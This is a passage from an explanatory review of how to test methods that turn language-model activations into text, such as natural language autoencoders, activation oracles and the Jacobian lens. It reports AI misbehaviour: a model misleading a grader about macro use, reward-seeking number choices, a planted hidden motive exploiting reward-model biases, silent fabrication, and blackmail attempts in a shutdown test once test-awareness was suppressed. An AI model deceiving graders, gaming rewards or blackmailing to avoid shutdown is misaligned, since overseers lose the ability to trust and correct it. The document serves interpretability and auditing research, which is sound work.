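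The oracle succeeded more clearly when they pushed Qwen's activations slightly toward pirate talk. The output looked almost unchanged, and a language model that read it did not detect the shift, but the oracle did.

A tester can also make the method look worse than it is by giving it too few activations. When Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack, it scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activation of the final token and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. Only the higher score beat the baseline, in which Qwen3-8B was given the full text. A more capable model would probably be a harder baseline to beat.

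### Activations from the wrong text

A tester can check whether an explanation depends on the activation at all by giving the explainer an activation from a different text and judging the result against the original text. For an NLA, the tester can simply keep the existing explanations and have the judge compare each one with a different text from the collection. If the share of true claims hardly falls, the claims were general enough to fit almost any text.

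In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that 24% of an explainer's detailed claims are true. A tester pairs each explanation with the wrong text and finds that 15% of the claims are true of that text, because many texts contain a date or mention London. The activation then accounts for at most 24 − 15 = 9 percentage points of the reported accuracy.

If the explainer read some claims correctly and guessed the rest, with 15% of the guesses coming out true, then it read 9 ÷ 85, or about 11%, of its claims from the activation. This share is higher than 9% because the explainer would have guessed some of those claims correctly anyway.

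The nine points are a maximum because an explainer that recovers only the subject of a text can still guess better than chance. If it detects Korean history, it will mention Korean kings, who are more likely to appear in this text than in a random one. If the tester repeats the comparison with other texts on the same subject and 20% of the claims are true of them, only four points depend on details beyond the subject. A developer should therefore report both comparisons.

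Sometimes the problem is visible without any calculation. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen arithmetic problems and asked the oracle to predict the answer before the model wrote it. The oracle kept replying "10" and "12", whether the correct answer was 138 or −8369. (They did not check whether the correct number was among its next most likely replies.)

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used a related control for word analogies. The researchers combined activations into one vector that should represent an analogy's missing fourth word, then checked whether the explanation named that word. In "France is to Paris as Italy is to Rome", an explainer might mention Rome merely because it had detected Italy. The researchers therefore also explained the third word's activation by itself and counted separately the analogies for which these explanations never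 named the fourth word. Their controls indicated that the explainer mostly recovered the answer from the combined vector, but at later positions in the prompt this held only for the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B.

A mismatched text changes both the words and the model's internal state, so an explainer that only reconstructs the input would pass this control. A stricter version keeps the words the same and changes only the state. Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete version and one missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that Qwen wrote in response to both versions. They gave the oracle the activations for these phrases and asked whether information was missing. It gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. This result would undermine any claim that the oracle could detect when the model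 lacked a fact, at least for short phrases like these.

Researchers can also use training to give models different internal states. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used three versions of each model, each trained to hint at a different secret word, and gave them identical prompts, so an explainer can't tell which word belongs to which version by reconstructing the prompt. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used 20 such models and found that their oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads activations. An oracle that always gave the same word would be right for about 5% of the models, so the 21% is evidence that theirs read something from the activations.

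### A network that has learned nothing

Another control replaces the model with a network of the same design but with random weights. This network has learned nothing, so any explanation of what it has learned is wrong. If a method produces equally good explanations for both networks, the quality of the explanations is not evidence that they describe the trained model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux et al., 2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions. They had tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests, so some appeared significant by chance.

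The paper collects similar results from AI research:

- Attribution methods such as saliency can still produce plausible maps of images after researchers randomize the network's weights.
- Probes have recovered linguistic information with high accuracy from random representations.
- SAEs have found features that seem interpretable in language models with random weights.

Chance is part of the reason, but a random network also passes on information about its input, because different words produce different activations. A probe can therefore learn to separate reviews containing "awful" from reviews containing "wonderful", even though the network has no representation of approval.

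Méloux and colleagues argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives of this kind. They would score the explanation of the trained model, apply the same method to B random networks, and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) ÷ (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely score as well as the trained model. If none of 20 random networks reaches that model's score, p is 1 ÷ 21, or about 0.048.

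They tried this on BERT, an older language model, with probes that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model. But no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from the results for 100 random versions of the model. When the probes had to identify parts of speech, only the middle layers' results were distinguishable from those for the random versions.

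The control measures what the trained network adds, so these results do not mean that BERT lacks information about sentiment or grammar. Much of the grammatical information is already available from the individual words before the first layer, and the random layers preserve it.

What the test can show depends on the alternative used for comparison. In an experiment on Pythia-160M, researchers kept the trained representations of individual words, randomized everything after them, and used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and the difference was statistically clear by the end of the network. Comparing the later layers only with guessing would have made it seem that they added knowledge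 that was mostly already in the word representations.

These experiments used probes, and the control is harder to apply to written explanations. A verbalizer trained on a normal model might write nonsense about a random network because the activations are unfamiliar to it, and so pass the control for the wrong reason. A fairer test would train a new verbalizer and reconstructor on the random network, which takes much more compute. If their explanations had the same share of true claims about the text as the original verbalizer's, that share would be evidence only that activations carry information about the input.

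Passing the control doesn't make an explanation correct either, as a toy example in the paper shows. A model copies its input, 0 or 1, into two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either contains 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output, and so does one that mentions only B. To tell them apart, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by setting A to 1 when the input is 0. The output becomes 1, which the explanation that mentions only B doesn't predict. Méloux and colleagues consider this a deeper problem than chance findings, because more data of the same kind wouldn't solve it.

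### An explainer that knows different things

An explainer that starts as a copy of the target has the same general knowledge, so a correct answer could come from the explainer's own knowledge or from the target's activations. Using an unrelated model to avoid this ambiguity can greatly reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, its accuracy on currencies was 0%, compared with 79% for a copy of Llama.

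They instead gave the target and the explainer different knowledge by training one of them on biographies of people who do not exist. Each person had a country and five favourites, such as a food and a sport. In one version, these attributes fitted the person's name. Another version shuffled them, so someone called Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy. In a fantasy version, the attributes were made up too. The table shows the accuracy for Llama, averaged over the six attributes.

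| Version | Which model learned the facts | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit the name | Target | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled | Target | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Fantasy | Target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fantasy | Both | not tested | 35% | 24% |
| Fantasy | Explainer | not tested | 37% | 27% |

The first two rows suggest that the explainer was guessing from the names. LIT gave the right country 72% of the time when it fitted the name but only 3% of the time after shuffling. When the explainer received activations from the target that had learned the shuffled facts, its answers agreed better with the original facts than with the shuffled ones. (Patchscopes probably owes its 12% to its many attempts, since there are only so many popular sports and board games.)

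The zeros for the fantasy version are weaker evidence than they seem. The target had learned the facts, but the explainer had presumably never produced the made-up words, so it might have been unable to name them even if it detected something.

The last row is more damaging to LIT, which did about as well when the target had learned nothing about the people as when both models had learned the facts. A faithful explainer should have failed in the first case. Some of LIT's correct answers may be lucky guesses, because the explainer's training data had at most ten values per attribute, but the explainer could only have learned those values from its own training. If an explainer outputs facts that the target never learned, its correct answers about a target that did learn them are not evidence that it reads the target's internals.

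Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing oracles trained on more varied data. They rebuilt the shuffled version and gave the target model only a sentence with the person's name. The oracles, which had not been trained on activations from a model trained on the biographies, named the right attribute about 14% of the time on open models and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained copy of the open models scored about 5%. Since the facts were neither in the text nor in the oracles' training data, these results are evidence that oracles can recover some knowledge from activations. However, the untrained copy is a poor estimate of chance performance because it may score low simply by answering in the wrong form. The trained oracle's score when given activations for a different person would be a better estimate.

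The target's knowledge was also fragile. The trained models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes/no questions, where guessing gives 50%. The activations may therefore not have contained the facts in a form that any explainer could easily read. Li and colleagues used models of only about 8 billion parameters, so larger explainers may behave differently.

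Shared knowledge can also mislead a real audit. Qwen models know about subjects that the Chinese government censors, such as the persecution of Falun Gong, but refuse to discuss them or give false answers. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about these subjects. The oracle appeared to succeed, but it revealed the censored information more readily when the researchers ran it without any activations. Training it as an oracle had apparently weakened its own censorship. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version of the study, recommends running every oracle without activations as a standard check.

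### The wording of the question

Explainers that answer questions can also get information from the question itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained question-answering oracles from Claude Opus 4.6 and found that simple rewording of the questions shifted the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. In one test, the assistant had deliberately given a poor answer. The researchers could ask "Why did the assistant answer with this?" or ask whether it had answered that way out of ethical concern, but the second question contains the answer they were looking for.

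A question can also lead an oracle to give an explanation when there is nothing to explain. In a conversation about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about users choosing memorable brand names. Similarly, in the missing-information test, the oracle reported that something was missing in 59% of cases where the problem was complete. The developers suspect that their simple training made such failures worse. They give more weight to unprompted statements, because an NLA's verbalizer receives no question that suggests an answer, though it can still repeat patterns it learned during its warm start.

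Some of the sensitivity to wording comes from how answers are scored. Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "No" to any yes/no question. On a test of whether a model was deferring to a user's opinion, one oracle was 50% accurate, no better than guessing. But it generally assigned a higher probability to "Yes" when "Yes" was correct. AUC measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen "Yes" case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen "No" case. The oracle's AUC was 0.83, and it varied less with wording than accuracy did. Results can still be poor under AUC, however. Jakkli and colleagues measured only 0.60 on their own version of the task.

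A tester should write several wordings of the prompt before seeing any results, include some that suggest a wrong answer, and report the scores for all of them. Karvonen and colleagues wrote two prompts for each secret-keeping task and reported the better one. They chose it on separate validation prompts, which limits the bias but doesn't show how much the score depends on the wording. If a method beats the input-only baseline by five points but rewording changes its score by ten, the tester can't yet conclude that the activations helped.

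### When agreement with the input is enough

An explanation that fails these controls may still be a useful source of ideas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues often begin an audit with only a vague idea of why a model behaved as it did, and use explanations to form hypotheses that they then test by other means. For the unexpected reply in Russian, they find it hard to imagine a question that would have led them to the same observation. An explanation that restates part of the input can help in this way if it draws attention to a detail the reader had overlooked. Méloux and colleagues likewise exempt exploratory work from their proposal.

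This is a good reply to the charge that such explanations are worthless, but a developer then has to show that people or agents with the explanations find more correct hypotheses than those who spend the same effort reading the transcript. The evidence so far is mixed. In the search for a hidden motive in Claude Haiku 3.5, agents with an NLA succeeded more often than agents without one. But in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had agents predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour, and tools that read activations gave no improvement over reading the transcript. The results may differ because the model with the hidden motive had learned to conceal it, whereas the transcript may already contain most of the clues to how a model will respond to an edited prompt.

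## How to test claims about what a model is thinking

While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used NLAs to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't acknowledge it in its output. Bazzani and Mossing give this as an example of how NLAs help in audits. Readers can't tell from the transcript alone whether such an explanation is right, because whether a model writes about testing may not show whether it suspects a test.

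Researchers therefore test something else that should hold if the claim is true. They change how much a situation resembles a test, edit the supposed thought and see whether the output changes, plant a fact in a model and look for it in the explanations, or compare the explanations with results from another tool.

### Making a suspicion more or less likely

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer named Kyle is going to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

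Nobody can observe whether Opus held that belief. But the researchers could change things that ought to strengthen or weaken it and check whether the explanations changed as well. They did this in three ways:

- They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts of real use.
- They steered the model, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations while it writes. The direction was the difference between the activations for a prompt stating that the model was undergoing testing and those for a matched prompt without that statement.
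- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. A multiple-choice question about a chemical compound became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab.

The researchers counted a transcript as aware if a grader flagged at least one explanation from 50 random tokens, the same procedure that produced the 26% for SWE-bench Verified. The grader flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%) from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated 4% as an approximate noise floor. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten Opus never mentioned a test in writing. The rate was 16% on a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding. Anthropic reports that it was below 1% on ordinary claude.ai conversations.

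The other two manipulations also worked as predicted. Steering towards "test" raised the reading on all six evaluations the researchers tried, and steering away from it lowered the reading. The more realistic prompts gave equal or lower readings on all 11 evaluations, though several differences were no larger than the noise.

The measure therefore responds to the right kinds of change, but it may respond to something other than a belief that the model is being tested. Rewriting a prompt changes its text as well as its realism. The verbalizer started as a copy of Opus 4.6 and can presumably recognize SWE-bench problems, so it could recover a problem's subject from an activation and add the benchmark's name from its own knowledge. One excerpt that counted as awareness reads "Consistent with swebench task format". A model could represent that a task fits this format without believing that it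 was being tested at that moment.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that a verbalizer is less likely to add such inferences than a model that answers a follow-up question, because the verbalizer receives a single activation instead of the whole transcript. An input-only baseline would show how much of the difference between evaluations and real use comes from the wording alone. Steering leaves the prompt unchanged, but it adds a direction derived from a statement about testing, so the verbalizer may just be describing what the researchers added.

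### How much the awareness readings can bear

The noise floor is uncertain because it comes from only 50 coding transcripts. Two of them were flagged, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. The readings of 16% and 26% are above that range, but a reading of 6% or 8% might not differ from the rate for real coding work.

Counting a transcript as aware after a single flag also magnifies the grader's errors. If the grader wrongly flags a share q of explanations, and its errors are independent, the share of transcripts it wrongly counts as aware is

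1 − (1 − q)⁵⁰

If the grader wrongly flagged 0.6% of explanations, it would produce a reading of 26% even if the model were never aware of being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%, which is good agreement but can't rule out an error rate that small. The claude.ai conversations are better evidence for the grader, because a reading below 1% implies that it wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 5,000 explanations there. Its error rate could still be higher on text that looks like a benchmark. The researchers report that the hardest part of designing the grader was distinguishing direct references to a test from descriptions of a task's format.

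The measure can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail test, Opus often wrote that it suspected a test, but the NLA measure detected this suspicion less often than Opus stated it. This is partly because only some tokens are sampled. If the suspicion appears in the explanations of only 1 token in 100, a sample of 50 tokens will include one in about 40% of transcripts. But the researchers also found that the suspicion was missing from explanations of tokens right next to the written statement, and more sampling elsewhere would not fix that.

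They conclude that the measure is relative and uncalibrated, so a reading of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions. Comparing two versions of the same evaluation seems safer than comparing different evaluations, since the blackmail test would rank too low on this measure.

### From rabbit to mouse

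Researchers can vary the situation to test whether explanations change with the model's belief. They can also change the activation directly to test whether the model uses what an explanation describes. An NLA makes this convenient because its reconstructor turns an edited explanation into an activation.

In the couplet about the carrot, the explanation of the line break suggested that Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese" throughout that explanation. With z for the original explanation, z′ for the edited one and R for the reconstructor, the direction of the edit is

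Δ = R(z′) − R(z)

They then changed the model's activation h at the line break, only at the layer the NLA reads:

h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ ÷ ‖Δ‖

Dividing Δ by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the size of the push relative to the activation. With α = 0.5, the push is half as long as the activation. A push of that size at right angles to the activation turns it by about 27 degrees, which is a substantial change.

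At α = 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at roughly 50%, because many completions were partly incoherent, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". They suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, may span several tokens, or may be reconstructed imperfectly.

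In a more direct version of the experiment, the researchers replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited text, but Opus did not change its rhyme. The same replacement consistently made Claude Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse" when they used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence against an explanation, since the researchers may have edited the right content at the wrong layer.

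A successful edit supports only the edited claim. The explanation of the line break also contained the invented quotation about a white jacket. That quotation appears in both z and z′, so any effect it has on the two reconstructions largely cancels when the researchers subtract one from the other. The rhyme would probably have changed in the same way if the rest of the explanation had been entirely false.

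Even the edited claim remains somewhat uncertain, because the edited text contains the word "mouse" and the push might make the model more likely to write "mouse" whatever it had planned. One could check this by applying the same push to a couplet whose explanation doesn't mention a rabbit. If the model writes "mouse" just as often there, the experiment provides little evidence of a plan.

### From reward to penalty

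The researchers' other experiment avoids naming the desired output. During their audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the model was told not to use macros, but it used one anyway and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. To study such reasoning in a simple setting, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a system prompt with a formula that set the reward at 0.2 for an even number and zero for an odd one. A user then asked for a random odd number. Opus almost always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. Without the formula, it always gave an odd one.

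The explanations at the closing bracket of the formula indicated that even numbers earn a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and averaged the direction of this edit across five explanations. They added the average to the activation at that token, and repeated the procedure ten times with new explanations. Opus gave odd numbers much more often, and all of its answers were still numbers.

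Adding a random vector raised the share of odd numbers less than the edit did. This control matters because Opus gives odd numbers by default, so any disturbance that made it lose track of the formula might have looked like a success. The edit is also better evidence than the mouse experiment that the model's representation of the reward affects its choice, because the edit specifies neither an odd number nor any particular answer.

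But a random vector is a weak control, because most random directions in an activation don't correspond to anything the model uses. A stricter control would change another word in the same explanation, preferably to something equally negative, and steer the model just as strongly. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and on sampling settings, and the researchers could not reproduce it on Anthropic's public interface. The experiment supports a claim about how Opus handled this formula under particular settings, but it does not confirm the explanation of the macro case, which involved a different model and a more elaborate motive.

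### Planting something to find

Another way to obtain a correct answer is to train it into a model. The version of Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits the supposed biases of reward models is the main example. Before giving the model to auditing agents, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran its NLA on nine prompts, including "What is your hidden goal?" and a request for an omelette recipe. Explanations at the start of the assistant's turn mentioned the planted motive more often as the NLA's training went on, and sometimes named the invented Oxford study. (Mentions also jumped about halfway through training, for reasons the researchers don't understand.)

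The agents then investigated the model under several conditions. All of them could talk to it, and some also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for its training data.

| Training data the agent could search | Result without an NLA | Effect of adding an NLA |
|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% of audits won | 12–15% won |
| First training stage only, which contained the invented study | Search alone did well | No benefit |
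| All stages | Fewer won than with the first stage only | More won |

More data made the search harder, apparently because agents assumed that misbehaviour comes from later training and looked there. When they had only the first stage's data, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. In a typical success without training data, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then read explanations that linked this to known biases of reward models. The NLA mainly helped agents connect odd behaviours to a common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of such behaviours they found.

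These win rates measure how useful the explanations were to an agent, not how often they were true. Suppose an agent reads 300 explanations, of which three name the planted motive and 30 name a motive the model does not have. The agent wins if it follows up the right three, even though 10 of every 11 motives named were invented. An agent that investigates poorly could also have a lower win rate despite accurate explanations.

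To estimate how often explanations invent a motive, researchers would also have to run the procedure on a model without the planted motive and count the explanations that mention one. Bazzani and Mossing included such a comparison in a test of silent fabrication. They gave Qwen3-8B 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a citation, that it could not complete because necessary information was missing. They kept the cases in which it reliably made up an answer without saying so. A judge then decided whether explanations of the made-up passage indicated that the information was fake, as in "mock license records". On transcripts without a fabrication, the judge wrongly found such an indication about 1% of the time.

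Even a false-positive rate of 1% can be too high for searching large numbers of transcripts. If 1 transcript in 200 contains a fabrication and the method detects half of them, then among 20,000 transcripts it will correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 199. About a fifth of the flagged transcripts will contain a fabrication. Bazzani and Mossing found that results on this test varied a lot between training runs, so they did not use it to rank NLAs.

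Adding a concept directly to the activations gives the tester more control. Bazzani and Mossing added directions for 58 concepts at layer 12 of Qwen3-8B, after checking that each direction made the model write about its concept. They dropped xylophones, which failed this check. An NLA trained on layer 24 named the concepts more reliably when it received activations from layer 12 or 18 than from layer 24. So a thought missing from an explanation may still be present at a layer the NLA didn't read.

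### Planted motives and ordinary causes

Karvonen and colleagues doubt that success at finding planted motives carries over to a model's natural behaviour. The narrow training used to plant a motive tends to leave conspicuous traces. For example, an agent can find a secret word by looking for concepts active at the start of the assistant's turn but absent from the prompt. The cause of an ordinary mistake is usually something in the prompt, so it does not stand out this way.

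In one of their cases, Gemma-3-27B said that a short random-number program returned values from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the program's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The original names had caused the error, but an explanation that mentioned them would not have shown this, because they were visible in the program whether or not they affected the answer.

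NLAs, activation oracles and SAEs did not help an agent predict the effects of such edits, although their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour. For only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour did a judge find an explicit statement in the NLA explanations that the relevant part of the prompt caused it, so the agent had to guess at causes from concepts that appeared near each other.

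This test is hard in one respect, because nobody knows how well any tool could predict the effects of the edits without running them. It also covers only behaviour that a change to the prompt can explain. Karvonen and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for harder cases that have no clean edit, such as a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

### Reading the same activations with another instrument

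Anthropic tries to corroborate NLA findings with independent methods before fully trusting them. Attribution graphs largely supported the NLA's account of the rigged tool, but they consist of SAE features, so they can only confirm content for which the SAE has a feature. In the audit of the altered Haiku, the SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but apparently none for the biases of reward models, so its failure to show the planted motive was not evidence against the NLA's explanations.

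The Jacobian lens works without a trained text writer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces it as a way to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculated how a small change to an activation affects the model's final layer, and averaged this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final ÷ ∂h_ℓ

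The lens multiplies an activation by J to estimate its effect at the final layer, then uses the model's own last step to turn this estimate into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Because the output is a list of tokens, it can't contain a false sentence. But the lens represents thoughts as separate tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two words, and a list containing "user" and "Russian" doesn't show how they are related. Some lists make no sense to a reader. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some token positions add a lot of noise to the average. Their improved version mostly discards these positions and recovers intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably. The outside commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues include Neel Nanda's replication of some of the original findings on an open model.

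The lens gives the same result as the NLA on the altered Haiku's hidden aim. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of the model's answers, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted aim. The auditing game lacked this control, but the control tests the lens, not the NLA.

For evaluation awareness, the researchers scored each activation by how strongly the lens ranked "fictional" and "simulation" compared with 100 unrelated words. An activation that the NLA procedure had flagged as aware scored higher than an unflagged one about 85% of the time. The score also passed the three tests Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used. It followed the steering on all six evaluations, it fell on all 11 evaluations with more realistic prompts, and it was higher on 12 of the 16 evaluations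 than on the coding transcripts. The blackmail test had one of the highest scores, which supports the suspicion that the NLA measure had undercounted awareness on that test.

The researchers also used the lens to test whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. In the blackmail scenario, they removed the directions for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation" from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. The share of transcripts in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 of 180. In most transcripts it still refused on the ground that blackmail is wrong. The fall to 3% is hard to interpret because the removed directions are defined as those that make the model produce such words. The rise in blackmail attempts is more informative, and suggests that the model had held back partly because it recognized the test.

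### When instruments disagree, or share a mistake

The lens contradicts the NLA on the English prompt that Opus answered in Russian. NLA explanations referred to Russian at the positions before "vodka", but an agent using the lens found words in several languages there and none specific to Russian.

Other evidence does not settle the disagreement. Opus still answered in Russian after the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the reply did not depend on that word, but other cues in the prompt could have been enough to cause it. The faulty training examples explain why the model switched languages, but not what it represented at a given token. Karvonen and colleagues add that the explanations may not have been necessary to find the cause. They described the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. One model included faulty training data of this kind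 in its first three suggestions in all 10 attempts, and the other did so in 6 of 10, although the people who wrote the description already knew the answer.

The agent saw lens readings from only one layer, so the lens may have missed a representation of Russian that the NLA detected. The verbalizer may also have guessed Russian from the tone of the prompt. To help decide between these possibilities, researchers could change "Russian" to "Spanish" in an early explanation, steer the activation to match, and see whether the language of the reply changes.

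Agreement between two instruments is weaker evidence if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each falsely indicates suspicion in 10% of transcripts. If their errors are independent, both will do so in 1% of transcripts, but if the same texts mislead both, the figure could be as high as 10%. An NLA and a lens could share errors because they read the same activations. If the model represents the word "benchmark" simply because a problem looks like one, both instruments may detect it, and a reader may mistake it for suspicion both times.

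The benchmark behind the Russian comparison depends more directly on the NLA, because its correct answers came from the NLA study. It has 18 claims about six transcripts, and an agent with lens readings did about as well as one with an NLA on four of the six. If an NLA explanation was wrong about Russian, the agent with the NLA earned credit for repeating the mistake, and the agent with lens readings lost credit for not repeating it. The researchers acknowledge that their ground truth comes from a potentially unreliable tool.

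### An influence that may have changed nothing

Even an explanation that correctly identifies a thought may not indicate whether the thought mattered. In *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome*, Sood tested this on released NLAs for a Qwen and a Gemma model. The models answered each opinion question twice, once on its own and once with pressure towards one option. The pressure could be a stranger's stated preference or a claim that most people in a survey had chosen that option. Sood counted an answer as swayed if it changed to the suggested option.

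A simple classifier then predicted three things from the words of the explanation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.992 for the model's answer and 0.814 for the direction of the pressure, but only 0.601 for whether the pressure had changed the answer. The next table compares that last prediction with two alternatives.

| Kind of pressure | From the explanation | From the model's answer alone | From the activation, with a probe |
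|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger's preference | 0.601 | 0.616 | 0.683 |
| A survey result | 0.577 | 0.579 | 0.859 |

The explanations were no better than the answer alone, which is already in the transcript. They scored higher on another set of questions (0.829–0.920), but that set had only 32 distinct claims, and Sood suspects that their similar wording made the task easier.

Sood also added a sentence to each of 200 explanations, saying either that the user's opinion had influenced the model or that it had not. The true sentence helped the reconstructor no more than the false one. Training would then not have rewarded the verbalizer for including this information. Šekrst and Geld draw a parallel with human psychology, where people's reports about their own minds can fail to match the processes that govern their behaviour.

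Sood tested a language model as the judge and did not use it because it failed. He added a word to every explanation of a swayed answer and to none of the others, then showed the judge one explanation of each kind. A judge that noticed the word would have scored 100%, and guessing would have scored 50%. The model scored 43.0% for Qwen and 70.5% for Gemma. A judge that finds no sign of an influence in a set of explanations may therefore have overlooked one.

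The probe's score of 0.859 indicates that some activations contain information about whether pressure will change the model's answer. Bazzani and Mossing had suggested that activations may carry little information of this kind, because scores on their hint test stopped improving early in training. But the probe may have learned to detect questions to which the model has no firm answer. That would help it predict which answers pressure can change, even if the activations contain no record of a change.

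## How to assess methods designed to invent less

Training on reconstruction reinforces false claims as readily as true ones if they help rebuild the activation. Several groups have therefore changed the training. Some reward agreement with the source text, while others restrict what the explainer receives, replace prose with texts that anyone can run through the model, or train the target model itself to be easier to read. Each method does better on the quantity its developers trained it for, but finding out whether it also invents less about things the training never covered, such as a model's intentions, requires a separate test.

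### Fact-checking names and numbers

The forum study that swapped the names in NLA explanations also tried to correct them. Its author added a fact-checking score to the reconstruction reward. Software picks out the names and numbers in an explanation and searches for each one in the text that produced the activation:

g = names and numbers found in the text ÷ all names and numbers in the explanation

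If an explanation mentions Jake and the number 17 and the text contains only Jake, g is 0.5. The author continued training his NLA for Qwen3.6-27B with this score and measured the results on data not used in training:

| Further training steps | Fact-checking score | FVE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.124 | 0.413 |
| 400 | 0.268 | 0.417 |
| 800 | 0.417 | 0.419 |

The score more than tripled and reconstruction got no worse. This is useful because false names had carried much of the information in the original explanations, and the NLA can evidently work without many of them. But about 58% of the names and numbers still did not appear in the text.

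Exact matching could also reward copying, because the verbalizer can often recover the last few words of the text. An explanation with three correct names and two wrong ones scores 0.6, while one that only repeats a name from the end of the text scores 1.0 and tells the reader less. The score also ignores what the explanation says about a name, so "Jake sued his employer" scores 1.0 even if the employer sued Jake. Small numbers will match many texts by chance. Exact matching also counts "US" as an invention if the text has "United States".

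The author also had ten language models compare explanations from before and after the change. The judges preferred the new explanations 83.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for ordinary reconstruction training. Because they considered whole explanations, this makes it less likely that the NLA merely learned to satisfy the matching software. But these preferences don't measure how many claims are false. A more direct test would score only the claims that contain no names or numbers, such as "the writer is apologizing". If these also became more accurate, the improvement would extend beyond what the reward measured.

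For audits, the greater worry is that the reward penalizes any claim that isn't in the text. When Claude was apparently planning to rhyme on "rabbit", the word had not yet appeared, so a verbalizer that reported it would have lost points. Enough of this training might teach a verbalizer to leave out the information that an auditor can't get from the transcript. One could test for this by planting a secret word in models and checking whether the NLA names it less often after fact-checking training than before. The forum study did not include such a test.

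### Reconstructing the text before answering questions

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) aim only for agreement with the source text. In the first step of their method, AVPO, an inverter (a language model with an adapter for reading activations) reconstructs a text from the activation of its last token. In the second, an unmodified language model answers questions using only the reconstruction. If an answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the reconstruction lacked the fact or the second model misread it. An activation oracle answers in a single step, so its errors are harder to trace.

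The inverter first learns to reproduce texts of up to 64 tokens. It then writes eight reconstructions of each text, which the researchers score as follows:

R = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × anchors

The gist and detail scores measure how well the second model can answer one question about the text's overall meaning and one about a specific fact. The anchor score compares names and numbers:

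anchors = 2 × number in both ÷ (number in the text + number in the reconstruction)

If the text contains Alice, Paris and 2024, and the reconstruction contains Alice and London, the anchor score is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 2) = 0.4. Omitting a name lowers this score, so a reconstruction can no longer get a perfect score by repeating one safe name. Training then makes the best reconstruction in each group more likely relative to the worst, a step Zhao and colleagues call preference optimization.

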